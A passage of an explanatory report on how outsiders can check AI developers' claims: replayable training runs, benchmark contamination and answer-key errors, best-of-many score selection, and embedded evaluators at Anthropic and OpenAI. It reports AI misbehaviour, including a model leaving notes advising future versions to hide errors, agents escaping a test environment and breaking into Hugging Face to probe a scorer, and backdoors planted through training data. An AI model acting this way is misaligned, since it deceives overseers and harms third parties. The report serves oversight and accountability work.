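A few projects publish the training process as well as the final weights. Marin, which began at Stanford University in 2024, releases its data recipe, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). With these, a skeptic can count the failed experiments, add up the computing time and search the training data for test questions, which isn't possible with the weights alone.

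On September 2, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced Marin's largest run so far, using computing power donated by the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's engineers, expects pretraining to finish on December 1. It has publicly predicted the model's score on a standard benchmark, based on runs 300 times smaller. Publishing a prediction in advance is a good safeguard against choosing the most flattering benchmark afterward.

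Open training currently produces weaker models. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) puts Marin's latest finished model, Snowball, nine to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, by the project's own evaluation rules. Feuer says little high-quality data for the later stages of training is public, and other new labs buy it privately.

Even if a developer publishes all its training data and the full recipe along with the weights, that doesn't prove the data produced those weights. Someone who follows the recipe exactly will get slightly different weights, because different chips round numbers differently. A developer that had secretly added documents teaching the model to misbehave on a certain trigger phrase could therefore blame the resulting difference on rounding.

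### OPEN-1B, a training run that outsiders can replay

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to replicate a small model of 1.6 billion parameters exactly on different hardware. The researchers' company, Gensyn, wrote software called RepOps that gives the same result to the last bit on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. It does every addition in a fixed order and calculates each random number from a seed and a position, so the result does not depend on how many chips share the work. An earlier system, described in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), achieved exact replication on three types of NVIDIA chip for models of up to 117 million parameters.

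OPEN-1B's pretraining consisted of 80,957 steps. In each step, 48 chips processed a batch of text, usually 4.7 million tokens, and adjusted the weights slightly. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a hash (a fingerprint like a checksum) for every step. Outsiders can then verify the run collectively:

1. An auditor chooses a step and loads the last checkpoint before it. If the checkpoint is not from just before the chosen step, the auditor first replays the steps in between, of which there can be up to 99.
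2. The audit software works out from the seed and the data which passages the cluster used in that step, and in what order.
3. The auditor's machine does the work of all 48 chips, one after another, and combines the results in the same order as the cluster did.
4. It updates the weights and calculates a hash. If this equals the published hash, the step happened as Gensyn declared. If a single bit of the weights differs, the hash will not match.
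5. Other auditors check other steps. Each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so if every step matches, the published data and code must have produced the final weights.

At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, one H100 chip would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step, about a day to replay the steps between one checkpoint and the next, and about two and a half years to replay the whole run. That is why they want many auditors. An auditor could lie about having checked a step, but anyone who doubts the report can repeat the check.

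Spot checks are not enough to rule out tampering. One step contains more than 1,000 passages of text, and Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few pieces of data can plant a hidden behavior. If Gensyn had tampered with one step, auditors who replayed a total of 1,000 steps would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The paper does not give the number of steps outsiders have checked so far.

The run used 48 H100s for 29.5 days, or about 34,000 chip-hours. Donaghy and colleagues give no price, but at the $2.90 an hour that Vergnes paid, the run would have cost roughly $100,000. They used Google's cloud, which may have charged more. Training was about five times slower than with standard software, and nearly seven times slower when the cluster also calculated the hashes. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OPEN-1B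 averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo.

Gensyn has a commercial interest in verifiable AI. Its network is built around the idea and has its own crypto token, according to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*. RepOps is also proprietary, so auditors check Gensyn's claim with Gensyn's own software. An independent version of RepOps that produced the same hashes would make the audit more convincing.

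The method does not yet scale to the models most people argue about. Replaying a step requires the weights and the optimizer's records of past adjustments, which take ten bytes per parameter in Gensyn's setup. That is 16 GB for OPEN-1B, which a good home computer can handle, but 10,000 GB for a trillion-parameter model. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining also took about 850 times as much arithmetic as OPEN-1B's. If V3 had been five times slower to train, training would have cost $28 million instead of $5.6 million, and a complete audit would have cost about another $28 million. The audit covers only pretraining, and models such as R1 gain much of their ability in later stages.

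A developer would also have to show auditors every document in its training data. Gensyn could do this easily because it used four public collections of text. Companies that have bought private data or face copyright lawsuits over what they collected have strong reasons to refuse.

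## Can a score be trusted when the test is secret?

Contamination is hard to avoid even for a careful company, because models learn from text copied from the web, where published test questions soon appear along with solutions and discussion. Keeping the questions secret guards against this, but it also prevents outsiders from reading them, checking the answer key or seeing how the grader marked a response, so mistakes in the test may go unnoticed for a long time.

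### Who has seen the questions?

Anyone can download a public test set. Only the owner and people the owner approves can see a private set. A semi-private set is also unpublished, but some third parties may have seen it, usually because the test ran on their machines.

To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send every question to the developer's servers. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but the developer could save the questions and have its staff work out the answers. Outsiders can't check a developer's promise not to do this, so a private test set is fully private only until someone uses it on a hosted model. Open-weight models avoid this problem because the evaluator can run them on a machine with no internet connection. In August 2026 Google DeepMind began piloting tests in cryptographically secure environments, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's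 first double-blind AI evaluations* as a way to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models.

The voting site LMArena shows how much material can reach developers this way. A company that serves its own model there receives every prompt sent to that model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's prompts. When they raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. That is a fair reason not to apply the figure to LMArena's own rankings. The experiment still suggests that a model can gain from seeing similar questions, even if it never sees the test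 itself.

### FrontierMath and its owner

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. A program checks the final answer, which is often a whole number.

When Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024, it did not say that OpenAI had paid for it. Its contract barred it from disclosing the funding without OpenAI's permission, which it received shortly before OpenAI announced o3, a model that set a record on the test. Most of the mathematicians who contributed to the test had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

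Epoch AI set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problem statements, and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was preparing as a held-out set. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the score, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI had also agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

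In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the messaging about the held-out set muddled. He also objected that OpenAI would own and see even the statements of those problems. His objection is good because a company with strong mathematicians can solve the problems itself. Epoch AI withheld more when it added Tier 4, a group of exceptionally difficult problems. OpenAI has 28 of that tier's original 48 private problems, with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20.

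A held-out set allows a test for contamination without access to the training data. A model that had studied the problems OpenAI holds should do better on those than on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on the held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
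| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, and the Tier 4 gap is the opposite of what cheating would produce, which is mildly reassuring. But Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out problems, so the comparison there could easily miss an advantage smaller than about 15 points, the size at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Even when a test question is secret, published work may contain a shortcut to its answer. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

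### Errors in 42% of the problems

Early human reviews had suggested that about one FrontierMath problem in 20 needed correction, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on an agency's blog. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total was higher after human checking, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

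Scores rose on the corrected test, but the models stayed in much the same order. A wrong answer key lowers the score of every model that solves the problem correctly, so the old test ranked the models more accurately than it measured their abilities.

Outsiders had little chance of finding these errors, because Epoch AI has published only 12 problems. Mathematicians could recheck the problems they had written, and OpenAI had most of the solutions. Other developers couldn't inspect the questions Epoch AI used to rank their models, and they can't inspect the corrections either.

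### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench uses real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, and both the bugs and their repairs are public online. A model receives the bug report and the code as it was before the repair, and must write a fix without seeing the tests used to check it. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

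In February 2026, 18 months after releasing that set, OpenAI published an audit that found serious faults in it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task did not specify. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
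- In 18.8%, the tests checked work that the task had not requested. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had a mixture of faults.

OpenAI deliberately examined problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If none of them could be solved fairly, a perfect programmer would score at most about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, which left very little room to measure progress.

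Models also passed tests they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not clearly call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which later version of the software had introduced the parameter.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official solutions, and another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. For some problems, each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task. Gemini needed only a problem's identification number. This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the test during training, but OpenAI doesn't say how many problems were affected, so nobody can correct the models' scores.

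OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but retracted this advice in July after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. A separate review, with five engineers on each task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

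The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers thought the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests were too lenient, which helps a weak solution pass. The faults they reported in about another 25% would mostly make a correct solution fail, so 80.3% is higher than it should be. The best model may have guessed the unstated requirements or seen the original fixes, or the engineers may have rejected some solvable tasks.

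### Who found the faults, and how long it took

| Test | Who could read the questions and answers | Who published the audit | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Anyone | OpenAI, which had curated the set | 18 months after release |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | Anyone | OpenAI, which had recommended it | About 5 months after the recommendation |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most problems | Epoch AI, which had created the test | 18 months after the announcement |

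SWE-bench Verified was open to everyone, and its audit still took as long as FrontierMath's, but outsiders had noticed problems earlier. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that researchers had warned in peer-reviewed work for years about contamination and wrong answers in coding benchmarks. Anyone who suspects OpenAI had a commercial reason to discredit a test its rivals compete on can also read the tasks and judge for themselves. With FrontierMath, they have to accept Epoch AI's count of its own errors.

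Future audits should be quicker. AI systems did much of the search for faults in both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI thinks such a thorough review was impractical until recently. But outsiders can only use AI to review questions they are allowed to see.

### Publishing the best of ten

A developer can get an inflated score by choosing which result to publish, even if the test has no errors and no model has seen it.

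Suppose a lab trains ten variants of a model, and all ten would average 70% on a test in the long run. Each measured score includes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, so some variants get 67% and others 73%. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The lab can therefore expect its highest-scoring variant to score 1.54 × 3, or about 4.6 points, too high. It publishes 74.6%, the score that variant actually got on the test.

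| Equally good variants tested | Average gain from publishing only the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 27 | 6.0 points |

A skeptic who tests the published variant on new questions should expect a score of about 70%. Rerunning the original questions may not expose the problem. If the variant scored well because those questions happened to suit it, it will score well on them again.

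Real variants gain less than the table shows, because they share most of their training and tend to fail the same questions. If their scores correlate at r, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured r in a family of small models they had trained. It was 0.46 when they simulated drawing new questions at random, which would cut the gain from 4.6 points to 3.4. When they drew whole subjects at random for one of the tests, r rose to 0.92, which would cut the gain to 1.3 points.

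### The dispute over LMArena

LMArena turns its votes into scores, and the difference between two models' scores predicts how often voters will prefer one to the other. Developers could test unreleased variants there under code names, and LMArena published a score only for the version they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic labs between January and March 2025. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

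They also tested the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them.

Arena, formerly LMArena, replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It was right. If the reported margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, two identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But the noise also supports the researchers' criticism, because a company that may keep the higher of two scores benefits from it. With the same margins, the best of 27 equally good and independent variants would gain about 22 points from noise alone.

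Arena estimated that testing 50 variants raised a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the benefit shrank as new votes came in, which is plausible because more votes reduce noise. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* produced much larger gains, but Arena pointed out that it used an arbitrary spread between variants. The paper also gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. The simulated variants also differed in real skill, so part of the gain came from finding a better model, which is a legitimate use of testing.

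Arena said its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public response avoided what he considered the main issue, that a vendor could test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

The rules have improved since. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, treats a score collected before a model's release as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. These new votes gradually remove the effect of luck on the score. A developer that offers a model on the site before its wider release must also confirm in writing that the released version is identical. But developers may still test several variants in private and withdraw them, and the policy does not require anyone to publish how many were tested.

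### Most neighboring ranks are too close to call

Yang and Chen also examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 395 models by their average on six tests. They compared neighboring models from different developers and found that only three of the 394 gaps were larger than chance in the choice of questions would explain. This is partly because most neighbors are bound to be close in a ranking of so many models. Readers should ignore a difference of one place in a table like this, though the result doesn't show that the models are equally good.

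For those three, they asked how many hidden variants the higher-ranked developer could have tested before its lead stopped being significant. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors, and a developer that tested only one variant would need a lead of just 1.64. In the simplest version of the calculation, the lead would still be significant if the developer had tested about 13 variants. If it had tested 27, the number Meta tested on LMArena, the lead would be significant only if the variants' scores had a correlation of at least 0.69. Allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs raises the required correlation to 0.85. Outsiders cannot measure that correlation because they never see the discarded variants.

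Yang and Chen don't accuse any developer of hidden testing, and some leads were large enough to hold up even if it occurred. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors passed every correction they applied for 27 variants.

### What would make a secret test easier to trust?

The owner of a test could publish retired questions along with the answer key, the models' responses and the grades. Outsiders could then look for errors like those Epoch AI found, and developers could challenge their old scores. The release would come too late for someone choosing a model today, and the owner would have to keep paying for new questions. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI would also need OpenAI's permission to release the problems that OpenAI owns. Delayed release is still probably the best of these remedies for finding faults, because anyone can eventually check the test.

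Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The owner of a private test could publish most of this without revealing any questions.

Some tests need no secrecy because nobody knows the answers yet. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, consists of 68 problems of Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. Outsiders can read the questions and check any proof. GPT-6 Astra solved only two problems (3%), so the test is of little use for measuring weaker models. A problem also stops being useful once somebody publishes a solution. The Lean statements may also contain errors, since AI wrote 18 of them and Epoch AI acknowledges in *Announcing FrontierMath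 Erdős* that its staff are not Lean experts.

Using several independent holders would limit the damage any one of them could do. If three organizations with different funders each wrote their own questions, a developer would have to obtain all three sets to cheat on every test, and a faulty answer key in one would probably show up as a disagreement with the other two. Government testers such as CAISI already keep some of their own benchmarks. The holders would need large sets, though, because with small ones chance could explain most differences between their results. Testing hosted models would still expose the questions to the developers.

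Rival labs have the skill and the motive to find faults. OpenAI audited two tests on which it competes with other developers, and Cohere researchers investigated a leaderboard that ranked Cohere's models. OpenAI is the only lab with access to FrontierMath, which is the worst arrangement because OpenAI can study the test and its competitors can't check it. Showing every lab the whole test would end that advantage, but also the test's secrecy. A sensible compromise is to give every lab the same random third of the questions, stop using that third for scores, and let them report the errors they find. The error rate in that third would also be a fair estimate of the error rate in the questions that remain secret.

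None of this prevents a lab from publishing only its best result. To prevent that, the lab has to name the exact model and the tests beforehand, then publish every score. Singh and colleagues proposed similar rules for LMArena, which would bar labs from withdrawing scores and set a public limit on how many private variants they can test at once, such as three. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards also ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer chose them before it saw any results.

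A lab could still run a public test a hundred times in private before announcing its list, and a cryptographic commitment would prove only that the list had not changed since then. A private test is better in this respect because the lab can't run it without the holder, who can count the attempts and publish the number next to the score.

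## What do outside evaluators get to see inside each lab?

Even evaluators who keep their tests private can't see how a lab trained its model, what its staff use it for, or what happened when it misbehaved. To check claims about these things, they have to work inside the lab. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let a few evaluators in, on terms that differ widely even within one company.

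### Claims that only insiders can check

Suppose a developer claims that it never rewarded its model for hiding mistakes. Outsiders can test whether the finished model hides them, but it might behave well only because it recognizes the test. Checking the claim directly requires reading the training tasks, the model's attempts and the reward for each attempt. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Outsiders know about those notes only because OpenAI published the finding.

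A company's use of its own models is just as hard to check from outside. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the risks of automating its research. METR read that section, along with a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*), which a reader with only the public version could not have found out.

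METR estimated in a companion study that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate relied partly on benchmark scores for unreleased models, which no outsider could have measured.

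Evaluators with inside access can also find that a company's reasoning is weak. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey about use of its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions.

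### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Only one outside team investigated at OpenAI, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Its three members spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

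Two of the three evaluators worked for METR and the third for another safety nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice. They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterward that the agents' outputs "were often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

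In its August report on the investigation, METR said that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The count is probably more reliable than the finding about motive, because investigators have to infer a motive from the agents' messages and reasoning, where unreliable AI analysis does the most harm. Without access to the main model, the investigators also couldn't recreate the situation to see whether the agents would attack again, or which instruction or reward had led them to do it.

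OpenAI could set these terms because it did not have to let anyone in. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not trigger California's reporting law, which covers a narrow class of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. Six days were far too few for a full investigation, but without them the public would have had only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts of the breach.

### Reasons for keeping people out

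Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing all safety-relevant information. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The company also withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture from the evaluators it admits.

The danger of misuse is a good reason not to put a pathogen study online, but a much weaker reason to stop a vetted evaluator from reading it on a company computer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research center GovAI, argues that embedding evaluators allows deeper assessments under stronger security controls.

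Trade secrets cause more trouble because the facts that rivals would most like to know may also show how risky a model is. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Labs do have something to protect, since Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people extracted training data or copied a model's abilities using only an API.

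METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details of what drives Anthropic's research speedup are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

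The public has to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence, because publishing that evidence might make the conclusion worse. This argument is coherent, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell its shares to the public that month. The same redaction can protect both investors and the public, so outsiders can't tell which concern decided a doubtful case. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see what is missing.

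Withholding customer data is the easiest restriction to defend, because customers have not agreed to let evaluators read their conversations. But if a company claims that almost none of its users get help with building weapons, and only its own staff may search the conversations, that claim stays at level 4.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behavior, lets the company withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. UA.News reports that OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because they could be unfavorable. The promise is useful, but Apollo will struggle to confirm that OpenAI has kept it, because Apollo can't inspect data it never receives.

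### The terms at each lab

Anthropic announced its terms for embedded evaluators on October 15, 2026. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* each set out the conditions of their own pilots. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the METR and Goodfire agreements. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed models used inside four companies, including Google and Meta, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A question mark in the table means the term is not established.

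| Lab and evaluator | People and time | What they can see | Staff interviews | Right to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR, embedded | 6 people; length ? | Internal systems, roughly as the company's risk staff do | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague, with exceptions | Yes, with no company veto | Narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Anthropic: METR, research speed | About 2.5 full-time staff; 11 weeks | Internal data, including scores of unreleased models | About 15 | Yes | Any non-public information |
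| Anthropic: SecureBio | ? | Risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | ? | Only with approval | ? |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face investigation | 3 people; 6 days | Material on the breach, but no queries to the main model | ? | Yes | Any non-public information |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | 6 people; 4 months | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Only staff whom OpenAI selects | Yes, two reports | Confidential information, including evidence |
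| OpenAI: METR | ? | Checkpoints, model outputs and monitoring records from one large training run | ? | ? | ? |
| OpenAI: Transluce | People ?; 6 weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts | Pre-approved staff, according to Mother Jones | Results on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | ? | Model internals during training | ? | Some findings | ? |
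| Google and Meta: METR | People ?; one-month window | Most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning | ? | Yes | None important to the conclusions, except where noted |

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators answer a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

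SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so when it publishes a favorable review, readers can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavorable one. METR's reviews don't have this weakness. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

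These terms are better than those of the research-speed study, in which Anthropic could redact anything non-public. McCandlish said the study was separate from the embedding program, so its heavy redactions don't show how Anthropic will use its narrower redaction power over METR's embedded team. METR promised to describe the scope, access and limits of its work in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

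Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. His reason is that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He is right that six people can't read everything a large company produces. They can check a few specific claims thoroughly, but that gives readers no assurance about the rest. Anthropic also chose its evaluator, METR, whereas bank examiners are sent by regulators.

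### OpenAI's four pilots

Apollo's six evaluators will have four claims to assess:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' controls.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

These claims are specific enough to be proven false, as Brundage and colleagues asked of verifiable claims in 2020, but outsiders could hardly test any of them on unreleased models. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining questions, and will list the questions it could not assess.

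Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish what it learns from interviewing employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest that the system was off. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

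The rule has some merit because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumors, and an official statement, unlike a casual remark, commits the company. But the rule gives OpenAI control over information that evaluators can't get any other way. An attestation is only the developer's word, so readers should give it less weight than something Apollo saw in the records.

METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. The two organizations have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

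Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring. Its staff start in early December, after OpenAI has approved each of them. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about such models. This restriction is serious because outsiders can already run some tests on released models but have no other way to examine internal ones. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's management. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

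Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a skeptic shouldn't count it as an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

### Was this "employee-like access"?

On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. He promised them "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, one of the four organizations that signed, says its access "is not comparable to" that kind of access. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged METR's assessment would be less expansive than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted evaluators to have roughly the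 same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". The approval rule is a problem here because an employee who has noticed something wrong may not want to raise it through the employer.

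Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support most of these criticisms.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI linked the program to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is a voluntary agreement from September in which AI companies promised independent assessments.

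The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ, but not why they fall short of Altman's promise. Anthropic had no standard to follow either, and a month earlier it came closer to what he promised. The November terms still clearly improve on the six days the three researchers had in the summer. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the early model checkpoints that the company has given outside testers since GPT-4, and the November terms go beyond those too. Transluce expects a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

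GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Six weeks or even four months on site falls well short of this and would not cover any model that OpenAI trains after the evaluators leave.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

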